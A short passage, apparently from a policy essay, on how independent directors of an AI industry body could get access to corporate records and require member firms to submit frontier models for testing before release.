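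Access to corporate records is a harder problem. Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect them, but directors lose that right when they lose their seats. The bishop in *Bishop Gassis v Corkery* asked for the charity's records a few weeks before the board removed him. The judge found that policy and personality conflicts, not retaliation, had led to his removal, but the bylaws allowed two-thirds of the directors to dismiss him without any reason. An independent director whom only the academy can remove would be in a stronger position to ask for records.

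Even that director could not inspect a model that B had never submitted. The membership contract would have to require each firm to submit its frontier models before release, and to tell the independent directors whenever it released one untested and explain why.
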